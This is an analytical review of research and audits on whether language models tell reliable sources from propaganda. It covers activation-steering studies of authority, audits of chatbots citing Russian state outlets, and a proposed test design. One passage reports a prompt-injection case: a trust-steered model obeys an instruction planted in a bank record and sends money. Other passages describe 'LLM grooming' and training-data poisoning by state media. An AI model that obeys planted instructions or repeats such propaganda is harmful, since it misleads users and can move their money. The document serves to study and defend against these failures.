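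Kumar and Chopra come closest to tracing how a source label affects the weight a text model gives a claim. For the models with public weights, they computed a source direction, which is the average activation with their note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" minus the average without the note. They computed a user direction in the same way, from notes attributing the same wrong answer to a user who claimed to be an expert. The table shows how much the rate of wrong answers changed, in percentage points, when they removed each direction.

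| Model | Direction removed | "Verified source" gave the wrong answer | User gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The two directions were almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 or more, but removing each one had a different effect. The effects were not fully separate in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

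In a further experiment, Kumar and Chopra chose the settings before seeing the results. They measured how the models' activations at the words of the attribution differed between source and user attributions, then added or subtracted that difference in 512 new prompts without changing the text. Shifting source activations towards user activations removed 55% to 61% of the difference in how strongly the models favoured the wrong answer. Shifting user activations towards source activations made the user's answer more persuasive. The shift also worked with three different wordings and with the attribution before or after the question. Because the claim was the same throughout, this is strong evidence that a model's internal representation of an attribution affects whether it accepts a claim. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the attributions may have differed in more than the speaker's identity.

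The effect also carried over to a more realistic format, simulated retrieved documents. Removing the source direction, which came from one-line notes, lowered agreement with wrong answers in these documents by 22.5 to 31.2 percentage points in four models.

A signal that can be read from a model's activations may have little effect on its behavior, as in Gemma 4. The fitted signal in Gemma's activations grew stronger as the wording of the note became more authoritative, but removing it lowered agreement with wrong answers only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Gemma was as easily misled as the other models, so something else in its activations must have produced the note's effect.

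These experiments connect an attribution to an answer, which *Brand-as-Memory* does not do. But they compare a "verified source" with a user, not a reliable source with an unreliable one. Kumar and Chopra also note that they did not test whether models still benefit from correct sources after such a removal. A model that had stopped using sources would also give fewer wrong answers on these tests.

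### One representation of authority or many

If a model understands what makes a source reliable, different signs of the same level of reliability should affect it in similar ways. An internal representation shared by those signs could explain how this happens.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found some evidence that models share a representation of expertise between writing style and source labels. The researchers wrote correct answers to the same questions in the style of an expert and of a beginner, without saying who had written them. The average difference in activations between the two styles gave them a direction. Subtracting it made several models less likely to follow a wrong hint from a "Board-Certified Physician". The label contained none of the expert's writing style, so the model seems to represent the two in a partly shared way. However, disturbing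 the activations might weaken any hint, so a comparison with random directions would make the result more convincing.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) seems to conflict with this, because it concludes that the three models it tested have no general "trust more" direction. The models followed wrong medical hints more often as the rank of the person giving them rose from first-year student to physician. Adding the activation difference that the physician's hint had caused on a particular question reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average difference across questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction.

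The results may conflict only because the researchers measured at different positions. Joswin and colleagues took activations at the last position, just before the model chose an option. There, a hint for option B and a hint for option C probably push the activations in different ways, so averaging would cancel much of the effect. In most models, Kumar and Chopra computed their directions at or near the words of the attribution, where the choice of option matters less.

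Joswin and colleagues also argue that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained probes to read the correct option from activations recorded without a hint. In Gemma 2 9B, on questions where the hint changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests instead that the probes were reading the option the model was about to choose. The correct answer could still have been present in a form the probes had not learned to read.

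The effect of expertise may also depend on who claims it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and that the models' activations did not represent that expertise. Whether the opinion began with "I believe" or "They believe" had a much larger effect. Both findings could be correct, because a user's description of themselves is a different kind of label from a third-person hint attributed to a physician.

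Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, measured trust by what models did rather than by their ratings. The researchers generated 2,000 conversations in which a user made a claim that the assistant could not check. Each had two helpful replies, only one of which relied on the claim. They then trained steering directions that made six models rely on users' claims more or less. In one test, Qwen3.5 27B read a bank record containing a planted instruction to send money. It ignored the instruction when steered towards distrust and sent the money when steered towards trust.

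Reliance is the right thing to measure, but these directions changed how much the models trusted everyone. That is a shift in criterion, and it doesn't show that the models can tell whom to trust. Training a direction to produce a behaviour also doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to produce it. The directions trained on the user's message and on the assistant's reply had little in common, yet both worked, so a successful direction need not be the model's only representation of trust.

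### What internal evidence of source discrimination would look like

No published study appears to trace how a label such as "state propaganda outlet" affects the weight a text model gives the outlet's claims. Research on knowledge conflicts is related. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), for example, studies how a model reports whether its answer came from a document or from its training. But a model could report this correctly without assessing whether the document was credible.

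The first evidence of source discrimination would be a representation shared by different wordings and by sources the model had never seen. A researcher could train a probe on activations for "state propaganda outlet" and "government mouthpiece", then test it on "a newspaper whose editors take orders from the ministry" and on an invented outlet whose articles always favour one government. The probe should succeed on these without responding to unrelated insults such as "boring newspaper". Its direction should also stay the same when the subject changes, unlike the probes for impossible numbers, which sometimes reversed.

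The representation would then have to affect the model's answers. To test this with patching, a researcher would have the model read an invented report and answer a question about the event, without mentioning credibility in the prompt. The researcher would copy the activations at the source label from a run that attributes the report to a state-controlled outlet into a run that attributes it to an independent one. If the patch changed the model's rating of the outlet but not its answer about the event, the representation would play no part in how the model used the report.

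The change should also depend on the claim. Copying in the state-controlled outlet should make the model less confident in a report that the state's army had captured a town, but not in a report that its navy had lost a ship. If confidence fell equally in both, the researcher would have found general distrust of the outlet. To respond correctly, the model might need to represent at least who controls the outlet and whom the claim favours, then combine the two at a later layer. A search for a single "credibility" direction could miss this, so failing to find one would not prove that the model can't discriminate between sources.

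## Audits of deployed chatbots and propaganda outlets

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots do not publish their models' weights, so outsiders cannot probe or patch the models. Auditors instead ask the chatbots about known propaganda claims and score the answers. Audits of the finished product test the combined effect of everything that shapes an answer, including the search system and the company's hidden instructions. Most recent audits concern Russian propaganda, and the debate about them began with one network of websites.

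### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network had about 150 sites in March 2025 and copied all its content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. bb.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026) reports that NewsGuard put the network at 370 sites by April 2026, 286 of them active. The German site alone published more than 800,000 articles in three years. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* (2026) reports that Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analyzed these articles and found that 80% of their sources were Telegram channels.

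Few people seem to read these sites. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found them so awkward to use that it doubted they were meant for people. In February 2025 it proposed that the network was engaging in "LLM grooming". The group's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines this as mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online to manipulate what language models write.

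There is some evidence that Russian propagandists have this aim. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian plans to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war. Neither source shows what the Pravda network's own operators intend. The network's awkward design is also weak evidence, because a site that copies posts automatically could be unpleasant to read whatever its purpose.

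### Five audits

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged NewsGuard's conclusions with a smaller audit of four chatbots. They asked each chatbot 13 questions eight times each, four times from Manchester and four from Bern.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, the Demos study by Miller, Perry and Devine mentioned earlier, concerns a different operation. The researchers turned 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice into 600 questions in English, French and German. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 narratives that had appeared since December 2025 and asked one neutral and one leading question about each. For the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers sought out topics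 that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover.

| Audit | Systems | Answers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | not stated | 33% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 chatbots | 416 | 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 models | 3,000 | 52% rejected the claim, 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing the sanctioned source, and 16.6% served the operation's aims |
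| NPR, August 2026 | 6 chatbots | 180 | About 75% debunked the claim |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 256 | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |

The headline figures for repeating or supporting a claim range from 5% to 70%, mostly because the auditors counted different things and asked different questions.

### What counts as repeating a claim

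The 70% figure includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. For example, the Global Disinformation Index asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine, and both Mistral and Claude repeated the claim that it had. Mistral answered yes, citing the Russian Ministry of Defence without any caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry, added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and said it could not find independent confirmation.

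Claude's answer is close to what a careful reader would want. The ministry is boasting when it says it captured a village, so its announcement should barely change a reader's belief about whether it did. The Global Disinformation Index considers the claim false. But a chatbot could not have inferred this from the missing coverage alone, because independent observers may also take time to confirm a real capture.

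Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers (0.70 × 0.28) and 34% of all Mistral's (0.71 × 0.48). These figures are much closer to those of the other audits.

Auditors also disagree about how to score answers that neither accept nor reject a claim. NPR called such answers "muddled" and counted them as failures. For example, Meta AI said that a French magazine had reported thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such story. Six paragraphs into its answer, Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation. Alyukov and colleagues recorded only whether an answer confirmed the false claim, so they would probably have counted a sufficiently hedged answer as a success.

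The next table separates the two ways of counting. Its figures for NewsGuard's audit come from the full results in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, where 18.2% of answers were inconclusive. Its figures for the Global Disinformation Index are calculated from the Index's percentages.

| Audit | Supported the claim | Supported it or left it unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
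| Sadeghi and Blachez | 33% | 52% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 5% | not reported |
| Miller and colleagues | 17% | 48% |
| NPR | not reported here | about 25% |
| Global Disinformation Index, Claude | 20% | 28% |
| Global Disinformation Index, Mistral | 34% | 57% |

The categories still do not match exactly, because Miller and colleagues' 17% includes answers that presented the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of a debate without endorsing it. But the table resolves the apparent conflict between NPR's reassuring figure and the Global Disinformation Index's alarming one. By the stricter standard, Claude failed on 28% of questions about poorly covered topics, and NPR's six chatbots failed on about 25% of questions about better-documented ones.

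### Which questions the auditors asked

The remaining differences depend largely on how obscure the claims were and how the auditors worded the questions. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every narrative in NPR's audit, while the Global Disinformation Index chose topics for which fact-checks were scarce. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are rare.

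Loaded questions make chatbots cite more state sources. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, Maristany de las Casas found Kremlin-attributed sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile post on flyingpenguin, says NewsGuard confirmed to a Swiss newspaper that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in NewsGuard's questions. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the wording contributed to NewsGuard's 33% figure.

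The audits also tested different kinds of systems. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web pages. Miller and colleagues included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien had been offered only to developers and had since been retired. A developer's version of a model may lack the search system and instructions built into the public chatbot.

None of the auditors sampled the questions people normally ask, so their percentages do not measure how often users encounter propaganda. The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate partly uses Google Trends to gauge interest in Ukraine, but people may not ask chatbots about the same things they search for on Google.

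### Data voids or deliberate grooming

Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly because of data voids. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all kinds of topics. Their three questions about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked produced no Pravda citations. All 34 citations came from narrower questions, 14 from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from questions that the researchers had based on specific Pravda stories, for instance about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

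This is good evidence that the network had not taken over answers on well-covered topics by April 2025, when the researchers collected them. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because grooming through search should work best in a data void. The narrow questions also closely followed the Pravda stories, so a search engine may have found those stories because the wording matched, even if better sources existed.

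Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered it, which they would not expect from an operation aimed at data voids. That is a reasonable point about the operators' intentions, but a network that publishes indiscriminately will fill some data voids by accident, and a chatbot's user receives the same false answer whether or not the operators intended it.

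Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. The other 17 of the 21 false answers did not cite it for that purpose. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, but Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Gemini must have got most of those claims elsewhere, perhaps from its training, other websites or the question itself.

More recent evidence also suggests that other Russian sources matter more than the Pravda network. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* summarises a study of 31,739 chatbot answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden, published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in November 2026. The researchers classified 4,531 citations as coming from sources that hostile states own or influence. Only 44 of these, about 1%, were to Pravda sites. The chatbots cited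 the Russian foreign ministry, Sputnik and long-established Russian-language websites far more often.

Counting citations understates the network's possible influence if its copies help a story spread to other sites. It could also overstate that influence, because many of the stories originally came from state media, where the chatbots could have found them.

### Training data

A bad source can affect an answer at four stages. The model may learn a claim in training, the search system may retrieve it, the model may give it too much weight, and the answer may omit the claim's source. Each stage needs a different remedy, and a false answer alone does not show which stage failed.

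Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in English training data rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise after 2024 was mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. From 2013 to 2025, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%.

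In some smaller languages, controlled outlets supply far more of the pages. The last column of the table gives their share, which is the first column multiplied by the second.

| Language | Pages from state media | State media pages from controlled outlets | All pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
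| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A language with a large share of state media can have a lot of controlled media, like Serbian, or none, like Nynorsk. State media account for only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, but this figure excludes private outlets and websites that repeat official material.

According to Li and colleagues, Waight and colleagues (2026) identified media coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual training data, continued training a model on it, and found that the model became more favourable to the Chinese government. In what appears to be the same study, published in *Nature* and described by NPR, researchers also found that commercial models described China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom.

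The extra training shows that state media can cause such a shift. The difference between languages is consistent with this having already happened in commercial models, but it could have other causes, since private writers in those countries may also praise the government or avoid criticising it. Developers could filter out state outlets, but copies of their stories on other sites would remain in the training data.

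The Institute of the Estonian Language isolated the effect of training by testing 60 models without web search. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute asked 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. Claude models did best, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 95.2, while Mistral's models were in the bottom third. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers and might have favoured other Claude models, but disinformation experts checked its scoring.

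Euronews (2026) reports that at least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned sources such as RT or Sputnik. The models could not search, so they had probably learned these references in training. Because Mistral did poorly even without search, a bad search system alone is less likely to explain its results in the Global Disinformation Index's audit, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model.

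### Search results

Auditors can mistake a search system's behaviour for the model's own. In early 2026, the research group Gazzetta and its partner Factnameh published an audit of how six models answered questions about Iran in Persian. They described DeepSeek and Mistral as having distinctive ways of choosing sources, but later discovered that OpenRouter, the service they had used to run the models, had sent both models' searches to Exa, an American search index.

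Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* (2026) withdrew the original reports and repeated the audit in two versions. In one, five models each used their own provider's search system. In the other, those five plus DeepSeek and Qwen used Exa. In each version, every model answered 36 questions in Persian and 12 in English, twice, for a total of 1,152 answers across both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers without being told which model had written them, giving 1 to an answer that agreed with the Iranian state's narrative, 2 to a balanced one and 3 to one that challenged it.

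When the models used their own search systems, their average scores ranged from 2.42 for Gemini to 2.61 for Claude. On the shared index, all seven scored between 2.42 and 2.50. Gazzetta concludes that much of the behavior that had seemed to come from the models themselves came from the search layer.

This conclusion holds for the averages but not for how the models reacted to wording. The researchers asked about each topic in both the state's vocabulary (how Iran's enemies had exploited an event) and the opposition's (why the event had moved millions). On the shared index, the gap between the two scores was about three times as large for some models as for others, reaching 1.5 points for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. The averages don't show this difference, because a model that scored 1.75 on the state's wording and 3 on the opposition's would have the same average as one that scored 2.25 and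 2.5.

The wording of a question can also affect which articles the chatbot finds. When the search matches keywords, a question phrased in the state's vocabulary tends to retrieve articles that use the same vocabulary. A chatbot that seems to be flattering the user may therefore be summarising the articles that the user's words retrieved.

The user's language also affects which sources a chatbot cites and whether it searches at all. In the NATO centre's study, 34.6% of Russian-language answers about Latvia cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. Gazzetta found that Gemini ran a search for only 21% of the Persian questions, compared with 54% of the same questions in English, so most of its Persian answers relied on training alone.

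A search system can also return a lot of state-funded material that few people would call propaganda. On the shared index, 31% to 33% of each model's citations were to foreign-government-funded outlets such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda, while Iranian state, semi-official and licensed media together made up less than 16%. A model that discounted every state-funded outlet equally would lose about a third of its sources on Iran, including some serious journalism.

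### Weighting

A chatbot can read a document without relying on it in its answer, so whether it reads propaganda outlets is a poor measure of whether they mislead it. In the Global Disinformation Index's audit, Claude read more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral but drew on fewer of them in its answers. Mistral presented contested claims as true more often than Claude, although the researchers never saw it read TASS, RT or Sputnik.

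In a retrieval experiment, Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o, documents from outlets on different sides of territorial disputes. When a model read only one country's media, its answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. When the researchers pooled the conflicting propaganda from all the countries that claimed a territory, the models' answers depended less on the language of the question. But the answers did not become more accurate, and their agreement with Wikipedia was at its lowest.

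Removing bad sources is a partial test of how much they influence an answer. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its search. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Claude agreed with the false or contested claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to interpret. With only 34 pairs of answers, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but there is no sign that blocking these sites would have corrected most of the bad answers. Claude may have found the same claims elsewhere or accepted them from the question.

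NPR noticed that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, but the same pattern could arise even if it weighted every source well. When a topic has few reliable articles, Claude would have more state-aligned sources to draw on, and the claim would be harder to debunk.

### Attribution in the answer

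Chatbots often do not tell users where a claim came from. In the NATO centre's study, 773 answers drew on selected Russian state media outlets, but only 42 named the outlet in the text. In the rest, users could identify it only from a link. According to an Arabic-language report by Al Jazeera, Gemini and Claude rebutted many of the false claims in the Demos study but often did not say that the claims came from an organisation linked to a Russian disinformation campaign.

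In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that ChatGPT and Gemini repeated content from Pravda sites without disclosing the network's ties to Russia, even though they also cited reports that documented those ties. This resembles the gap that Ahdritz and Kleiman found between recognising a bad source and using that judgement. It may not be the same failure, because a chatbot can cite a report after reading only a short extract from it.

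Copies make a source harder to identify. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models in the Demos study cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links, making one source look like many. Miller also says that 98% of the operation's pages allowed AI systems to extract unlimited text, and takes this as a sign that the operators designed the pages for machines. The critic at flyingpenguin points out that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically, and that Demos's own website has it too. The setting is therefore poor evidence of intent, but the copied links could still mislead a model.

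A chatbot may read sources that it does not cite. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. A citation also does not show that the chatbot accepted the source's claims. Gazzetta found that Claude cited state documents largely to rebut them. Iranian-linked outlets made up around 9% of Claude's citations when it used its own search, but that figure does not measure how often Claude accepted their claims.

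### Why a good answer does not prove understanding

Unlike laboratory experiments, audits show what a chatbot told users on a particular day, but even this takes repeated testing because answers vary. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating the takeover as fact. In Gazzetta's audit, 4% to 21% of questions received a different score on the second attempt, depending on the model and the search system.

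Repeating a test makes the result more certain but does not show why the chatbot answered as it did. Suppose a chatbot correctly denies that Ukraine shelled its own monastery. It may have discounted the claim because of its source, learned the facts in training, or found a fact-check in its search results. It may also generally challenge leading questions.

Changing only the source label would distinguish between these explanations, but none of these auditors did so. They also started from false or contested claims, so a chatbot that distrusts everything could score as well as one with good judgement. Gazzetta's scale similarly gives the highest score to answers that challenge the Iranian state, whether or not the state is right on that point.

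Occasionally an answer gives a more direct hint. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts instead of audited data. It connected the source to the reliability of a specific number. But it might have added the same caution about any unaudited petition. Testing this would require giving it the same figures attributed to a Taiwanese newspaper.

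## A test that would separate source discrimination from pattern matching

Two source labels often differ in several ways at once. In a 1951 experiment cited by Schuster and colleagues, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Oppenheimer had more expertise, different motives and a different nationality, and he was a person rather than a newspaper. Any of these differences could explain the result. A test of the label "propaganda" has to vary such attributes separately.

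The test proposed below combines separately published methods. No one appears to have run the full test.

### The closest existing study

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) combines more of the necessary conditions than any other study. It uses 500 invented situations in which two observers disagree, for instance about where something is. The prompt gives each observer's history, in which one was correct in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In one conversation, the model has to name the observer with the better record. In a separate one, it has to choose which report to support. The researchers then swap the two histories and measure how many percentage points the model's choices shift. The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled situations.

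| Model | Named the better record | Shift after exchanging the records | Shift after changing the order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

If nothing else favours either report, a careful reader would always support the observer with the better record, which would give a shift of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol did exactly this. Qwen3.8 27B identified the better record almost every time, but its choices did not depend on which observer had it.

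However, a forced choice hides how strongly a model prefers an answer. If a model thought a report 51% likely before the exchange and 49% likely afterward, its answers would also shift by 100 points. The observers also have no motive to mislead, so GPT-6 Sol could have scored perfectly while trusting each source to the same degree on every subject.

### Five hypotheses

A model could respond to the label "propaganda" in at least five ways. It might ignore the label. It might lower its trust wherever the word appears. It might distrust all state outlets equally, whatever they report. It might estimate how often an outlet is right and apply that one figure to all the outlet's claims. Or it might discount the claims that serve whoever controls the outlet and accept the rest.

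| Hypothesis | A paraphrase replaces the word "propaganda" | The outlet only studies propaganda | A state outlet's boasts and admissions | A state outlet has an excellent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the label | No effect | No effect | Equal weight | Same trust as any outlet with that record |
| The word lowers trust | The effect disappears | Trust falls | Both get little weight | Trust stays low |
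| The model distrusts a type of source | The effect remains | No effect | Both get little weight | Trust stays low |
| The model weights claims by reliability | The effect remains | No effect | Equal weight, set by the outlet's accuracy | Trust rises to match the record |
| The model weights claims by motive | The effect remains | No effect | Boasts get little weight and admissions get a lot | Trust in boasts rises if the record includes boasts |

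Replacing the label with a paraphrase can show whether a model is reacting to the word itself. Only the comparison of boasts with admissions shows whether the model distrusts all state outlets or considers their motives. A model may respond in more than one of these ways, so researchers should estimate the size of each effect.

### One town and two governments

The simplest comparison, between one boast and one admission, could be misleading. The two claims, such as a captured town and a sunken ship, might differ in plausibility, and a model might rate bad news as more believable whatever its source.

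A better method is to keep the claim the same and change who controls the outlet. Suppose two invented countries, Velmar and Sorrin, are fighting over the town of Ansk, and each has a state outlet.

| | "Velmar has captured Ansk" | "Velmar has lost Ansk" |
|---|---|---|
| Velmar's state outlet | Boast | Admission |
| Sorrin's state outlet | Admission | Boast |

Each sentence is a boast from one outlet and an admission from the other. If a model is biased toward expecting a victory for Velmar, its belief in one boast and one admission rises equally. A bias against Velmar's outlet lowers its belief in one boast and one admission. Neither bias can therefore create a difference between the model's average belief in boasts and in admissions.

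Both sentences in the table name Velmar, so a model can't get the right pattern by doubting every report that names the outlet's own country. That shortcut would work if the sentences were "Velmar holds Ansk" and "Sorrin holds Ansk". Half the scenarios should name Sorrin in both sentences instead.

Each outlet also makes a neutral claim that neither government can gain from, such as how much rain fell in Ansk last month. A model that weights claims by motive should accept such a claim from either outlet.

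Some scenarios should reverse the usual connection between bad news and admissions. For example, a government seeking disaster aid gains from a high estimate of flood damage, so a report of severe damage from its outlet is self-serving, while a report of slight damage is an admission. A model that had learned only to believe bad news from state media would trust the first report and doubt the second.

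### Labels, paraphrases and decoys

The outlets are invented, so the model has only the prompt to go on. Each scenario appears with several descriptions of the outlet.

| Type of description | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison | "a newspaper that its readers own and fund" |
| Label | "a state propaganda outlet run by Velmar" |
| Paraphrase | "a newspaper whose front page Velmar's ministry approves" |
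| Evidence only | A list of the outlet's past reports and what proved true |
| Decoy | "a newspaper with a research unit that studies propaganda" |
| Decoy | "a newspaper that a court cleared of publishing propaganda" |

The decoys contain the word without applying it to the outlet. Language systems have had trouble with this distinction before. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) warns that content moderation systems can misclassify text that mentions harmful language to oppose it.

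The two decoys should not have exactly the same effect. Readers have no reason to distrust a newspaper for studying propaganda, but they might reasonably keep some suspicion of one that was charged in court, even if it was cleared. The second decoy can therefore reduce trust a little, but it should do so much less than the label does. Another version could attribute the label to a rival government, whose accusation is weak evidence.

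The evidence-only version is the hardest, because the model has to work out the motive for itself. For example, the prompt could list 40 past rumours about the war, half of them true, and show which ones Velmar's outlet reported.

| Rumours | True ones reported | False ones reported | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a new report, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for Velmar | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.11 | 53% |
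| Losses for Velmar | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 | 80% |

The ratios include a standard correction for small samples, which adds one reported and one unreported rumour to each group. Without it, the ratio for losses would be infinite. The outlet was right in 12 of its 20 reports, so a model that used only overall accuracy would give boasts and admissions the same weight.

### Records, style and competing reports

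Next, the researcher makes the label conflict with a track record. In some prompts, the "state propaganda outlet" has been right about 18 of its last 20 reported victories, while the reader-owned newspaper has been right about 10 of 20. A model that still prefers the newspaper is relying on the type of source. The record has to concern the war, because an outlet that reports rainfall accurately may still lie about battles.

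The newspaper's record is no better than chance, so its reports should have no effect. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) included such a source in a set of problems with exact Bayesian answers. When a user whose reliability was no better than random disagreed with Qwen2.5 7B, the model changed its answer 54% of the time. When an expert disagreed, it changed its answer 60% of the time. Without the random source for comparison, the model's response to the expert might have looked like sensible deference.

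In the first round of the test, every report uses the same plain sentence. The second round varies label and style independently, so each kind of outlet publishes both a sober report with named records and a sensational one with anonymous sources. Liao and Cao kept the reports in such pairs within 8% of each other in length.

Style could easily hide an effect of the label. When Pradhan and Goley asked six models which of several sources they would rely on most, the models chose a source with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, but only 7% to 36% of the time when the same source gave a bare figure.

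Finally, the outlet's report appears alone in half the prompts and beside a contradictory report in the other half. Both versions include irrelevant pages, as in the SMeL Test by Ahdritz and Kleiman. The lone-report version also needs the reader-owned newspaper, a control the SMeL Test lacked.

### Measuring the weight of a report

The main measure is how far a report changes the model's belief in a claim:

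weight = log-odds after the report − log-odds before the report

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A report that raises a belief from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, so its weight is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2. A rise from 5% to 32% has the same weight, though it is fewer percentage points. If a model followed Bayes' theorem, the weight would equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and a worthless report would have a weight of 0.

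Researchers can calculate log-odds from the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no", as Liao and Cao did after a rating from 1 to 7 failed to produce usable answers. If a model reasons before answering, or its developer hides the probabilities, researchers have to repeat each prompt and count the answers. If all 20 answers are "yes", the odds are infinite, so researchers usually add half an answer to each count. This limits the log-odds to about 3.7, so the test would not detect a belief stronger than that.

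The model should rate each claim near 50% before it reads a report, so that its rating can move in either direction. Guan planned to keep only claims that two of the models rated between 20 and 80 out of 100 before anyone endorsed them, but the spiritual claims fell below that range. A pilot study could find claims rated near 50% before the main test. Asking each question without a report also shows whether the model already favours one of the invented countries.

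The motive score combines the weights:

motive score = average weight of admissions − average weight of boasts

Every prompt needs a second version with the answers in the opposite order, and prompts with two reports also need versions with the reports in both orders. The descriptions should be about equally long, because if the label were longer than the paraphrase, length alone might change the results. Zhang and colleagues found that adding irrelevant material of a fixed length reduced the effect of text order in Qwen3.5 27B from 41.8 points to 16.0.

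Researchers can prevent models from memorising the test by generating new countries and outlets each time, an advantage Ahdritz and Kleiman note in their own method. Schuster and colleagues also removed invented names that turned out to have Wikipedia articles.

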